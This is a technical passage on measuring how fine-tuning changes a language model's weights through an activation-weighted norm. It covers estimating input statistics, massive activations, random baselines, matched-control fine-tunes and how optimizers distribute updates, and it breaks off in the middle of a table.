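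One needs more tokens than these formulas give, because tokens from the same text resemble each other. Adding more texts generally helps more than using longer ones. Some directions may also get nearly all their energy from rare material, such as a formula or a foreign name, which a small sample can easily miss.

GPTQ used 128 segments of 2,048 tokens from C4, or 262,144 tokens in total. That is about five tokens per input coordinate in the widest layers of OPT-175B, which have 49,152 inputs. For ROME, Meng and colleagues used 100,000 samples of the layer's input from Wikipedia text, or about 16 per coordinate in GPT-2 XL.

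The effect of sample size varies by model. When Zhang and Yang removed half of the prunable dimensions from a family of vision models, increasing the calibration set from 100 to 4,000 images raised accuracy from 61.1% to 70.0% for the mid-sized model but only from 82.5% to 83.3% for the largest.

C can have low rank even when it is computed from enough text. *Quantizing Looped Transformers* (2026) examines Huginn-3.5B, a model that runs the same blocks repeatedly on each input. In one layer with 10,560 inputs, only 43 eigenvalues of C exceeded a thousandth of the largest on the first pass. The inputs still occupied a narrow subspace when the number of prompts rose from 50 to 1,000. Including later passes raised the count 7.8-fold, so the first-pass statistics had missed directions that the inputs occupy in later passes. Checking whether the rank grows with more text helps distinguish this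 problem from a shortage of text.

### Damping and shrinkage

GPTQ's damping, 1% of the average diagonal entry, raises every eigenvalue of C by the same amount δ. ROME's formula has no damping term.

One percent sounds negligible, but the average diagonal entry equals the average eigenvalue, and a few large eigenvalues can hold that average far above the rest. Take a layer with 1,000 inputs and a total energy of 1,000, so that δ is 0.01:

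| Number of directions | Eigenvalue | After damping | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 60.01 | 0.02% |
| 90 | 4 | 4.01 | 0.25% |
| 400 | 0.0975 | 0.1075 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 500% |

For half of the directions, damping now makes up most of the damped value. A weight change with Frobenius norm 1 in those directions has a true mean squared effect of 0.002, but the damped matrix gives 0.012. Damping also lowers the inverse's eigenvalues in those directions from 500 to 83.

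Shrinkage is a related correction for sampling error. It mixes C with a multiple of the identity that has the same total energy:

C_α = (1 − α)C + α(tr(C)/n)I.

Shrinkage lowers the large eigenvalues and raises the small ones, which counteracts the spread that sampling creates. Statisticians have formulas for choosing α from the data, usually by minimising the expected squared error of the whole matrix. That error depends mostly on the large eigenvalues, so minimising it doesn't guarantee good estimates of the small ones.

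Like damping, shrinkage adds a multiple of ‖ΔW‖_F² to the measured value, which becomes

(1 − α) tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) + α(tr(C)/n)‖ΔW‖_F²,

and its last term is α times the value expected for a random change of the same Frobenius norm. If the true effect is 2% of that random value, shrinkage with α = 0.1 raises it to 11.8%. A change that hardly affects the output would then look much less unusual.

Compression results are a poor guide to how much this matters. Zhang and Yang varied their damping constant a hundredfold on one vision model and accuracy moved by less than 0.06 points, but the smallest eigenvalues may still have changed. The trace needs neither correction, but steps that need an inverse are worth repeating with a different δ to see whether the answer changes.

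The number format used to sum C can also introduce errors. Float16 can only hold numbers up to about 65,500, so squaring an input of 256 causes an overflow. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes activations in Gemma-3 that exceed this limit even before squaring. C should be summed in float32 or higher precision. Float32 keeps only about seven decimal digits, so work on the smallest eigenvalues may need float64.

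### Massive activations

A few tokens can have far more influence on C than their number suggests. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median in the same layer. They found such values in a few fixed coordinates of the residual stream:

| Model | Largest value | Median | Tokens affected |
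|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | First token; first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | First token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | First token; punctuation; words such as "and" and "of" |

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or two early blocks write massive activations into the residual stream, usually in their feed-forward step, and that blocks near the end cancel them. In the seven Llama and Qwen models they tested, over 98% of vocabulary tokens triggered massive activations when placed first. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the trigger to a single coordinate of the input to that feed-forward step, the same one for every text in a given model.

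The effect on C depends on the layer. Suppose one LLaMA2-7B token has values of 2,622 and 1,547 in two coordinates, while ordinary tokens have a root mean square of 0.3 per coordinate. In a text of 2,048 tokens, that token accounts for about 92% of the residual stream's total squared length. Normalisation then gives every token the same squared length, 4,096 before gains, so that token's share of the input to the query, key, value, gate and up projections drops to 1 in 2,048.

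Even so, nearly all of that energy is in two coordinates. The token adds 3,038/2,048, or about 1.5, to the larger coordinate's diagonal entry in C, where the average diagonal entry is 1. In a text of 128 tokens, it would add about 24. The learned gains may reduce this again, so the actual inputs are worth checking.

The down projection has no normalisation in front of it. *House of Cards* (2024) traces massive activations to the middle of the feed-forward step, where this layer gets its input. The down projection in the block that creates them is therefore the first place to check for a C that depends on only a few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues identify this as the second block in LLaMA2-7B and the seventh in Qwen3-8B.

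Small differences in how the text is prepared can change which token has massive activations. In one example from *House of Cards*, Mistral-7B had them at the first full stop, but when the model's beginning-of-text token was added in front, they appeared at that token instead. Some tokenizers add this token automatically and others don't, so two scripts can produce different C matrices from the same file.

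*On the Importance of a Multi-Scale Calibration for Quantization* (2026) reports that second-moment matrices also depend strongly on text length. It computes one average per text, then averages across texts of different lengths, so a token in a short text gets more weight than one in a long text. The activation-weighted norm as defined here weights all tokens equally. Either method can be reasonable, but their results aren't comparable.

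There are several ways to limit the influence of these tokens, and most amount to giving token i a weight ωᵢ. *SchurQuant* (2026) shows that the trace formula still holds with weights. After dividing by their total, the matrix is

C_ω = Σ ωᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ / Σ ωᵢ.

Setting ωᵢ to zero excludes a token, while setting it to the smaller of 1 and c²/‖xᵢ‖² caps the token's squared length at c². *Channel-Wise and Token-Aware Post-Training Quantization for Visual State Space Duality* (2026) goes further by normalising the error token by token in a vision model, because high-energy tokens would otherwise dominate.

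Excluding only the first token isn't enough for models like Mixtral, and this may also be why excluding that token made no difference to Delisle and Tan's result for Qwen-2.5-7B. Identifying the affected tokens by their values in the residual stream is better.

Discarding massive activations altogether would also be a mistake. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69.0% to 36.8%, but setting them to their average values left it at 68.9%. The model depends on these values even though they hardly vary, so a weight change that acts on them could matter a great deal.

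It is best to compute C from the ordinary tokens and report the others separately. This takes little extra work in layers with normalised inputs. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that normalisation turns different affected tokens into nearly the same vector, s, so one can store s for each layer and report ‖ΔW s‖/‖W s‖ next to the main result. The down projection needs its own check, because this finding concerns normalised inputs.

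### Splitting the data in two

A simple test of sampling error is to divide the texts at random into halves A and B and compute C on each. The split should be by document, because having parts of the same document in both halves would make the two estimates of C too similar.

One can estimate the sampling error of the squared activation-weighted norm by computing it separately on two halves of the documents. If the two values are 2.0 and 2.6, their average is 2.3 and its standard error is roughly half the difference, 0.3. Two halves give only a crude error estimate, so ten groups of documents are better if there is enough text. A large disagreement often comes from a few tokens, which one can find by sorting all tokens by ‖ΔW x‖².

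The same caution applies when comparing kinds of text. Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026), in *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, drew four random samples for each calibration recipe. With 3-bit GPTQ, adding task examples raised accuracy by 0.23 points on average, but only three of six models improved and the confidence interval included zero. Comparing just one sample from each recipe could have shown either a gain or a loss.

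Eigenvectors need a different comparison. When several eigenvalues are nearly equal, their individual eigenvectors can rotate freely among themselves from one sample to the next, even if the space they span is stable. Let V_A and V_B contain k eigenvectors from each half, as columns. Their overlap is

‖V_Aᵀ V_B‖_F² / k,

which is 1 for identical spaces and k/n on average for random ones. With k = 400 and n = 4,096, an overlap of 0.12 would be little better than the 0.10 expected by chance.

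The most useful test for low-variance directions is to choose them on A and measure their energy on B, as tr(V_Aᵀ C_B V_A). In the equal-energy example with 16,384 tokens per half, the lowest eigenvector of C_A has an energy of about 0.25 on A but about 1 on B, a fourfold gap caused by the search bias. If the energy is still low on B, this kind of text probably produces little activation along that direction. Otherwise, more text is needed to tell how much of ΔW lies in low-variance directions.

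Both halves will still agree if they share a mistake. Two common mistakes are counting padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a common length, and leaving out the beginning-of-text token. Printing the tokens of a few texts and marking which ones the script counted will usually catch both. Another useful check is to run one batch through the layer, average ‖ΔW x‖² directly, and compare the result with the trace computed from that batch's C. The two values should match to within rounding error.

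## Comparing the result with random weight changes

If fine-tuning changes a layer's output by 3%, that figure alone doesn't show whether training favoured the directions in which the layer's inputs have most energy, because almost any weight change of that size would change the output somewhat. The 3% has to be compared with the output change from a random weight change with the same Frobenius norm.

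### The expected value for a random change

Let the entries of an m-by-n matrix ΔW be independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s². Products of different entries then average to zero, so E[ΔWᵀΔW] = m s² I and

E tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) = tr(C · E[ΔWᵀΔW]) = m s² tr(C).

The expected squared Frobenius norm is m n s², because each entry contributes s². Substituting ‖ΔW‖_F²/n for m s² gives the expected value for a random change of a given norm, ‖ΔW‖_F² tr(C)/n. The ratio to random is the measured value divided by this expectation:

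ρ = n · tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) / (‖ΔW‖_F² tr(C)).

For C = diag(100, 1) and ΔW = diag(0.1, 1), the expected value is 1.01 × 101/2, or about 51. The measured value is 2, so ρ is about 0.04. Nearly all of this change acts along the second axis, where the input energy is 1, compared with an average of 50.5 across the two axes.

The largest possible ratio is n times the top eigenvalue's share of the total energy. A single gradient step reaches a ratio of n when measured on the example that produced it.

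Finding the expected value doesn't require drawing random matrices, but it helps to know how much the measured value would vary between draws. For Gaussian entries, its standard deviation is at most √(2/m) of its mean, where m is the number of outputs. With 4,096 outputs, that is 2.2%. A ratio of measured to expected value of 1.2 in such a layer is far larger than chance would produce, though the difference may still be too small to matter.

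Ordinary rounding should have a ratio near 1. Chee and colleagues prove that rounding evenly distributed weights to the nearest integer gives an average value of (m/12) tr(C). The formula above gives the same value, since a rounding error evenly distributed between −½ and ½ has a variance of 1/12. They also show that in OPT models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, GPTQ's error compensation reduces the value to at most 65% of that for nearest rounding. GPTQ's weight change has a Frobenius norm at least as large as nearest rounding's, so its ratio to random should be at most about 0.65.

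Low ratios are easy to misread when a few directions dominate C. If one direction out of 1,000 holds 90% of the energy, a change spread evenly over the other 999 has a ratio of about 0.1 only because it misses that direction. The ratio is worth recomputing without the tokens that have massive activations, especially for the down projection.

The ratio also depends on how the model is stored, because the Frobenius norm does. The earlier rescaling by diag(0.1, 1) leaves the measured value at 2 but lowers the expected value for a random change from 51 to 2, so the ratio rises from 0.04 to 1. Folding normalisation gains into the weights rescales them in the same way, so ratios are comparable only between models that handle these gains the same way.

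### Three baselines

Shiromani uses three random baselines for a measure of output divergence, and all three work for the activation-weighted norm too.

- **Independent Gaussian entries.** Every weight in the model gets a random change with the same variance. Comparing against this baseline captures everything about where the real change lies, including which matrices changed most.
- **Gaussian entries with each matrix's own norm.** The random change in each matrix has the same Frobenius norm as the real one. Any remaining difference comes from the arrangement of the change inside the matrices.
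- **The real change with its signs shuffled.** Every entry keeps its size and position but gets a random sign. Any remaining difference comes from how the signs of different entries combine.

The expectation for shuffled signs has a simple form. Replace ΔWᵢⱼ by εᵢⱼΔWᵢⱼ, where each εᵢⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The measured value becomes

Σᵢ Σⱼₖ εᵢⱼ εᵢₖ ΔWᵢⱼ ΔWᵢₖ Cⱼₖ.

The product εᵢⱼεᵢₖ averages to zero when j and k differ and is always 1 when they are equal, so only the terms ΔWᵢⱼ²Cⱼⱼ remain. Their sum is the diagonal weighting that Wanda uses. The ratio of the full value to the diagonal value therefore measures how much coordinated signs contribute.

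The two Gaussian baselines have the same expectation for a single matrix and differ only for a whole model. Suppose a model has two layers, each with two inputs and two outputs. Layer A is the running example. Layer B has C = diag(1, 1) and a change with a squared Frobenius norm of 9. The measured values are 2 for layer A and 9 for layer B, or 11 in total.

| Baseline | Expected total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
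| Gaussian, same variance everywhere | 258 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian, each matrix's own norm | 60 | 0.18 |
| Real change, signs shuffled | 11 | 1 |

The ratio rises from 0.04 to 0.18 when the baseline keeps most of the change in layer B, whose inputs have little energy. It rises to 1 when the baseline also keeps layer A's large entry on its low-energy input channel, so coordinated signs contribute nothing here. In the earlier example with correlated inputs, all three baselines have the same expected value for the row (1, 1), so its ratio of 1.9 comes entirely from coordinated signs.

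Statisticians use random sign flips for a similar purpose. Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, used them to separate real structure in a data matrix from noise whose strength varies between entries. In an example with one component, the usual method of shuffling the entries within each column found eleven. Flipping signs gave the right answer because it scrambles the structure but leaves each entry's magnitude in place. Weight changes also have entries of very unequal size, particularly when low-precision storage has kept the larger weights from changing.

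### Trained changes usually exceed the random level

A trained change should usually have a ratio above 1, because gradients are built from the layer's inputs. A theorem in *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* (2026) relates ΔWᵀΔW to C for a layer trained by full-batch gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. If the two were exactly proportional, the ratio would be n·tr(C²)/tr(C)². This equals 1 when all eigenvalues of C are equal and grows as they become more unequal.

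In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) measured the share of ΔW that lies in the 50 leading directions of each layer's inputs, then divided it by the share a randomly oriented change would have. Over 14 comparisons between base models and their post-trained versions, this ratio averaged 2.08 for query and key changes, with a range of 1.22 to 3.14, and 1.36 for value, gate and up projections.

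In a model with 4,096 residual coordinates, a value of 2 means that only 2.4% of the change's squared Frobenius norm is in the 50 leading directions, twice the share expected for a random change. In six of the models, those directions held 43–61% of the input energy. If they hold half, and the change is spread evenly among them and evenly among the remaining directions, the ratio to random is about 2.08 × 0.5 + 0.5, or 1.5.

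Much of the gap seems to come from the optimizer. In a smaller model, Pythia-410M, Ruscio and Thompson found that the raw gradient on ordinary text matched the inputs almost exactly, with 10 times the random share in the leading directions. Adam's step had 5.9 times the random share. For instruction and preference training, the ratio fell from 7.6 for the gradient to 3.1 for Adam's step. Two runs on the same data could therefore have different ratios to random just because they used different optimizers.

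### Altaf's study of rank measures

A random baseline is most clearly needed in research on the rank of weight changes. Altaf tested five rank measures, all computed from the singular values of ΔW, the factors by which ΔW stretches a set of perpendicular input directions. None of them uses C, so they describe how a change is spread across directions but not how it affects real inputs.

- The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest.
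- The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, after scaling them to add up to 1.
- The 90% energy rank is the smallest number of directions that hold 90% of the squared Frobenius norm.
- The participation ratio is 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is direction i's share of the squared Frobenius norm.
- The stable rank, defined earlier, equals 1 divided by the largest of those shares.

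Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on four kinds of text: instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled. Each run used the same optimiser settings and number of training tokens. For Qwen, Altaf also ran direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two responses. In a control run, Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initialisations of the same model.

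The table gives the results for Qwen as fractions of the highest possible rank.

| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | 90% energy | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.381 | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.531 | 0.365 | 0.093 |
| Python code | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.543 | 0.374 | 0.094 |
| Shuffled words | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.440 | 0.202 | 0.042 |
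| DPO | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.536 | 0.295 | 0.053 |
| DPO, half swapped | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.537 | 0.304 | 0.055 |
| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.178 |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.716 | 0.754 | 0.436 |

By threshold count, the weight change from instruction fine-tuning has 97% of full rank, compared with 99.6% for noise, so it looks almost random. But its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both results are correct, and they differ because the change has a few strong directions and many weak ones. The threshold count mostly counts the weak directions, while stable rank depends only on the strongest direction's share of the squared norm, which is 4.2% for the change and 0.6% for noise.

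The pattern also holds in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters, where stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise. *Reuse or Relearn?* reports similar concentration in models for satellite data, using 20 random updates of matching norm for each comparison.

### A random update that ruins a model

Earlier researchers compared released models by the effective rank of W itself. They found that post-training hardly changed it and concluded that post-training is superficial. Altaf repeated the measurement on Qwen3-0.6B, then added the random update, which has the same Frobenius norm as the real update in every matrix.

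| Model | Change in effective rank of W | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 59.5% |
| Base plus Gaussian update | 0.50% | 4.1% |
| Base plus real singular values in random directions | 0.48% | 5.8% |
| Released instruct model | 0.13% | 64.5% |

Effective rank can therefore stay almost unchanged whether the model is still a working assistant or has been ruined. A second Gaussian draw gave 4.8%. The random update with the real singular values is especially informative because it matches the real update on the Frobenius norm, the spectral norm and all five rank measures of ΔW, and differs only in its directions.

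The instruct model answered in its own chat format, so part of its advantage could come from the prompt. When Altaf added the real update to the base model and kept the base model's prompt, accuracy was only 19.9%, because many answers reached the length limit. Of the answers that finished, 42% were right, compared with 7–8% for the random updates. The update's directions clearly matter, although their effect is smaller than the gap in the table.

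Random updates don't always do such damage. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) added a random change to GPT-2 Large, matching the norm of a fine-tuning change in each layer. The share of toxic outputs stayed at 4.8% and perplexity at 16.4, while subtracting the fine-tuning change cut toxic outputs to 0.8%. The size of the changes may explain the contrast with Altaf's result, where the update was 12.7% of the size of the weights.

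A Gaussian update has an expected ratio to random of 1 in both experiments, so a ratio near 1 can't show that a change is harmless. A larger effect on the model's predictions also doesn't necessarily mean more damage to its abilities. In Altaf's test, the real update produced a better maths model than the random update, even though it raised Wikipedia perplexity from 18.1 to 50.1 and the random update raised it only to 33.1.

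### Matched fine-tunes as a harder control

A ratio above 1 shows that a change isn't random, but this is true of nearly anything training produces. In Altaf's table, even the pretrained weights have a stable rank well below that of noise. Testing whether a change reflects the content of the training data requires a second fine-tune from the same checkpoint that differs only in that content.

In Altaf's controls on Qwen, the stable ranks for instructions, Wikipedia and code are within 0.004 of one another. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs was 65% for the real DPO run and 51%, close to chance, for the half-swapped control, but their weight changes have nearly the same shape. The strongest directions of the real DPO change overlapped about as much with those of the control (0.27) as with those of a second DPO run (0.28). Training on text in random word order produced the most concentrated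 change, which Altaf couldn't explain. On SmolLM2 the training data made more difference, but the instruction fine-tune still fell between Wikipedia and code.

Ruscio and Thompson found the same with a measure that does use the layer's inputs. They further trained one Pythia checkpoint in three ways, for 128 steps each. The share of query and key changes in the leading input directions was 6.9 times the random level for Wikipedia text, 3.5 times for instruction training and 3.7 times for DPO, even though the DPO runs hadn't learned a consistent preference. The Wikipedia figure is probably inflated, since the input directions came from the same corpus.

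Studies of harmful fine-tuning already use closely matched controls when measuring behaviour, and the same pairs of models would also suit weight measurements. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) compares a model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice with a placebo fine-tuned on correct advice, using the same base model and LoRA settings. The placebo's score on medical prompts didn't differ significantly from the base model's, while the harmful version scored 25.8 points below the placebo. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) uses fine-tunes on school maths as controls, with the same update budget as a safety defence. In two of four selected cases, these controls reproduced roughly a third of the rise in risk that followed the defence, while in the other two the risk fell.

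A control can have effects of its own. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs nearly every harmful dataset with a control that has the same prompts, domain and format. One control model, trained on secure code, shifted by 0.275 on the benchmark's scale, while no other control shifted by more than 0.090. Part of the shift after training on insecure code may therefore come from training on code, whether or not the code is secure.

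Matching training runs on one feature can also make them unequal on another. When Altaf trained Qwen on equal numbers of tokens, the code run took 680 optimizer steps and the instruction run took 1,840. Matching the number of steps required 2.5 to 2.7 times as many code tokens and raised the code run's stable rank from 0.094 to 0.114. This increase was larger than any difference between the original instruction, Wikipedia and code runs.

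Both the fine-tune and its control need repeat runs. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, compared which internal features of Qwen3-1.7B were active together before and after training. Two runs that differed only in their random seed were more than half as far apart as either was from the base model. Chen and colleagues also prove that, under a null hypothesis in which the base model is just another run, k reruns can't give a p-value below 1/(k + 1), however large the effect. The lowest possible p-value with four reruns is therefore 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes at least nineteen.

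## Finding how much of a change lies in low-variance directions

Breaking a change down along the eigenvectors of C shows how much of it lies in each input direction. The ratio to random gives only one number for a whole layer, so different changes can have the same ratio. For example, a ratio of 1 could come from a change that acts equally on all directions, or from one with a small part in the highest-energy direction and the rest where the inputs barely vary.

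### Size and effect profiles

Each eigenvector vᵢ of C, with eigenvalue λᵢ, has a share of the change's size and a share of its effect:

- The size share is pᵢ = ‖ΔW vᵢ‖² / ‖ΔW‖_F².
- The effect share is eᵢ = λᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼpⱼ.

```
D = W_new − W_old
λ, V = eigenvalues and eigenvectors of C, largest eigenvalue first
Z = D V
for each column i of Z:
    size[i] = squared length of column i
    effect[i] = λ[i] × size[i]
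plot the cumulative sums of
    size / sum(size), effect / sum(effect) and λ / sum(λ)
```

As a check on the code, sum(size) should equal ‖ΔW‖_F² and sum(effect) should equal tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ).

Take a layer with four input directions and a change with a Frobenius norm of 1:

| Eigenvalue | Share of input energy | Size share | Cumulative size | λᵢpᵢ | Effect share | Cumulative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
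| 100 | 90.0% | 1% | 1% | 1.00 | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 9.0% | 4% | 5% | 0.40 | 24.5% | 85.9% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 15% | 20% | 0.15 | 9.2% | 95.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.09% | 80% | 100% | 0.08 | 4.9% | 100% |

The last direction holds 80% of the squared Frobenius norm and about 5% of the effect, while the first holds 1% of the squared norm and about 61% of the effect. Removing the part of the change along the last direction would lower the Frobenius norm by 55% but the activation-weighted norm by only 2.5%.

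The third curve in the plot, the cumulative share of input energy, is for comparison. For a random change, the expected size curve is a straight line and the effect curve follows the input energy. If ΔWᵀΔW is proportional to C, the size curve follows the input energy instead. In the example, a random change would have 25% of its size in the last direction, so 80% is more than three times the random level. In real layers, low-variance directions can be so numerous that even a random change would have a large share of its size there, as in Kim's measurements of Qwen2.5-3B.

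The share of a change that lies in low-variance directions depends on the cutoff. If the cutoff includes the directions that together hold the last 1% of the input energy, the bottom two rows count, and they contain 95% of the change's size and 14% of its effect. If only the bottom row counts, the figures are 80% and 5%. Showing the curves or several cutoffs is therefore better than giving a single figure. An effect share of 5% does not by itself establish whether that part of the change matters for the model's behaviour.

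Because of sampling error, the eigenvectors need to come from one half of the texts (A) and the energies from the other (B), as described earlier. The effects of single directions then don't add up exactly to tr(ΔW C_B ΔWᵀ), because C_B is not diagonal in the basis of A's eigenvectors. If the difference is large, grouping the directions into bands of a few hundred helps.

A full eigendecomposition of an n × n matrix takes about n³ operations. Wen and colleagues needed only the 16 leading directions of each input matrix in Qwen2.5-7B, and a randomised method found them all in 6 seconds, compared with 123 seconds for the full calculation. Subtraction gives the combined shares of all other directions, but it doesn't separate directions with moderate energy from those with almost none.

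### Where gradient descent puts a change

Let xₜ be the layer's input at token t, and let δₜ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. The gradient for the weights is the sum of outer products

B = Σₜ δₜxₜᵀ,

so along any direction v it equals Bv = Σₜ δₜ(xₜᵀv). If every training input is perpendicular to v, then Bv = 0. Plain gradient descent only ever adds multiples of such gradients, so ΔW v is also zero, and every row of ΔW is a combination of training inputs. These are the inputs from the whole run, which may drift as earlier layers change.

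Exact zeros are rare in practice, so we need to measure how much of the gradient lies along each direction. Suppose a layer with one output gets two tokens, with inputs (10, 1) and (10, −1), so C = diag(100, 1).

| Output gradients | B |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (20, 0) |
| 1 and −1 | (0, 2) |

If the output gradients have opposite signs, the large first coordinates cancel and the whole gradient lies along the low-variance direction. If the signs are random, the squared gradient averages 200 along the first axis and 2 along the second, the same 100-to-1 ratio as the input energies. More generally, if the output gradients average zero and are independent of the inputs and of one another, the expected value of BᵀB is proportional to C.

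Ruscio and Thompson prove a bound that holds without these assumptions. The part of the gradient outside a layer's leading input directions can't exceed the size of the inputs outside those directions times the spectral norm of the matrix of output gradients. This limits the absolute amount but not the share. In the second row of the table, the part outside the leading direction is small but makes up 100% of the gradient.

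### What moves a change elsewhere

Cancellation of this kind can develop during training. If the loss is half the squared error and fitting the data perfectly requires the weight change M, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the remaining error along vᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ. With η = 0.01, the weight change along a direction with an eigenvalue of 100 reaches its target in one step. Along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.1, it covers 0.1% of the distance in one step and 63% in a thousand. After the first step, the contributions of different tokens cancel along the high-variance direction, and only the low-variance direction still receives updates. If M is equally large along both, the high-variance direction's size share is a million times the other's after one step and 2.5 times after a thousand.

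Adam can move a change out of the span of the inputs because, as *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) explains, it rescales each entry of the update separately. For example, if every training input is a multiple of (10, 1), so is the gradient, but Adam's first step is a multiple of (1, 1) because it gives every entry about the same size. About 40% of that step's squared length lies along (1, −10), where the training inputs have no energy. Rescaling can also move a change toward the leading input direction. If that direction is (1, 1) and the gradient is (3, 2), Adam's first step lies entirely along it. Muon's orthogonal steps stay within the span of the inputs but strengthen weak directions inside it.

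Weight decay subtracts a small multiple of W at every step, whatever the inputs are. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay of 0.1, a thousand steps shrink the weights by 0.1%. Comparing ΔW with −W along the low-variance directions can test for this, since decay alone would make ΔW a constant multiple of −W there. Rounding also adds noise, which is not concentrated in high-energy directions.

LoRA starts with the matrix B at zero and A random, so after the first step the rows of ΔW = BA are combinations of A's random rows. At rank 16 in a layer with 4,096 inputs, those rows capture on average only 0.4% of the input energy. When Wen and colleagues trained LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B, A captured more energy after training than at the start in most groups of layers, but less in one down projection.

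A direction may also have little energy in the text used for measurement but more in other text. Ruscio and Thompson computed the leading input directions on several corpora, then divided the share of a supervised fine-tuning change along those directions by the share for a random change. For Mistral-7B, the ratio was 2.2 with WikiText and 3.3 with OASST1, a set of assistant conversations. For Llama-3-8B, it was 3.4 and 4.2. Recomputing C on the fine-tuning data is therefore one of the first checks to run when a change seems to lie mostly in low-energy directions.

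### Estimating C from the weight change

If training made ΔWᵀΔW exactly proportional to C, one could estimate the input statistics from two weight files. *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* uses this idea to combine several fine-tunes of one model. An existing method, RegMean, picks the merged weights W that minimise the total squared difference from each fine-tune's outputs:

W = (Σₖ WₖCₖ)(Σₖ Cₖ)⁻¹,

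where Wₖ is the matrix of fine-tune k and Cₖ comes from its data. The paper's own method, ACTMat, replaces Cₖ with ΔWₖᵀΔWₖ.

For full-batch gradient descent, the paper proves that the angle between ΔWᵀΔW and the final C, each flattened into a vector, is at most the sum of three errors.

- **Cross terms.** Expanding ΔWᵀΔW gives products of each example at each step with every other. Only an example's product with itself contributes a term like xxᵀ. In the two-token case above, opposite signs give ΔWᵀΔW ∝ diag(0, 4), at an angle of more than 89 degrees to C.
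- **Correlation.** Examples with larger output gradients count for more. This error vanishes if the squared length of the output gradient is uncorrelated with the entries of xxᵀ.
- **Drift.** The layer's inputs change during training, but the theorem compares ΔWᵀΔW with C at the end.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the same estimate in *ACE-Merging* from a squared loss, where each example's gradient is 2exᵀ for a residual e. The average of (2exᵀ)ᵀ(2exᵀ) is proportional to C if the size of the residual is unrelated to the input's direction. This derivation applies to single examples and leaves out the cross terms.

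*Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* measured all three errors in ViT-B/16, an image model, on eight classification tasks. It reports relatively small values across layers and tasks, with drift the smallest. It also compared ΔWᵀΔW directly with C estimated from 300 samples, and the cosine similarity was consistently higher than when the identity matrix replaced ΔWᵀΔW. This direct comparison is important because the proof assumes that ΔW is a multiple of the summed gradients. That isn't true for AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay used to train the paper's image and language models, so the real angle includes a fourth error that the theorem omits.

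The merged models perform well, but that doesn't prove the estimate of C is accurate. On T5-Large, a language model fine-tuned for seven tasks, ACTMat reached 79.8% average accuracy, close to RegMean and 5.1 points above the next-best method that uses no data. When merging three reinforcement-learning versions of OLMo-3-7B, ACTMat averaged 54.2, compared with 49.4 for RegMean using C from real data. The estimate worked better than the real C, so at least in that case, it must have helped for some reason other than being close to C.

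### Too little change in the leading directions

Ruscio and Thompson tested whether ΔWᵀΔW is proportional to the input covariance in released language models. They divided each input direction's share of the change's size by its share of the input variance, a ratio that equals 1 in every direction if the two matrices are proportional. They measured query and key changes at one layer, two-thirds of the way through each model. The table gives the totals for the 50 leading input directions, along with the share for a random change, calculated from the model's width.

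| Change from the base model | Share of input variance | Size share | Size share of a random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 47.7% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 47.7% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 44.2% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruct | 61.0% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 42.7% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 46.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

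The leading directions receive a larger share of the change than expected by chance, but that share is 12 to 29 times smaller than their share of the variance. The rest of the change isn't necessarily in low-variance directions. Thousands of other directions together hold 39–57% of the variance, and these totals don't show how the change is distributed among them.

To find the cause, Ruscio and Thompson used their three 128-step training runs on Pythia-410M. These runs used fp32 and no weight decay, so neither weight decay nor bf16 rounding can be the cause. At four steps and three layers, they compared the raw gradient with the update the optimizer computed from it. The table shows the share of each that lay in the 50 leading input directions, as a multiple of the share expected at random.

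| Quantity | Wikipedia text | Instruction training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
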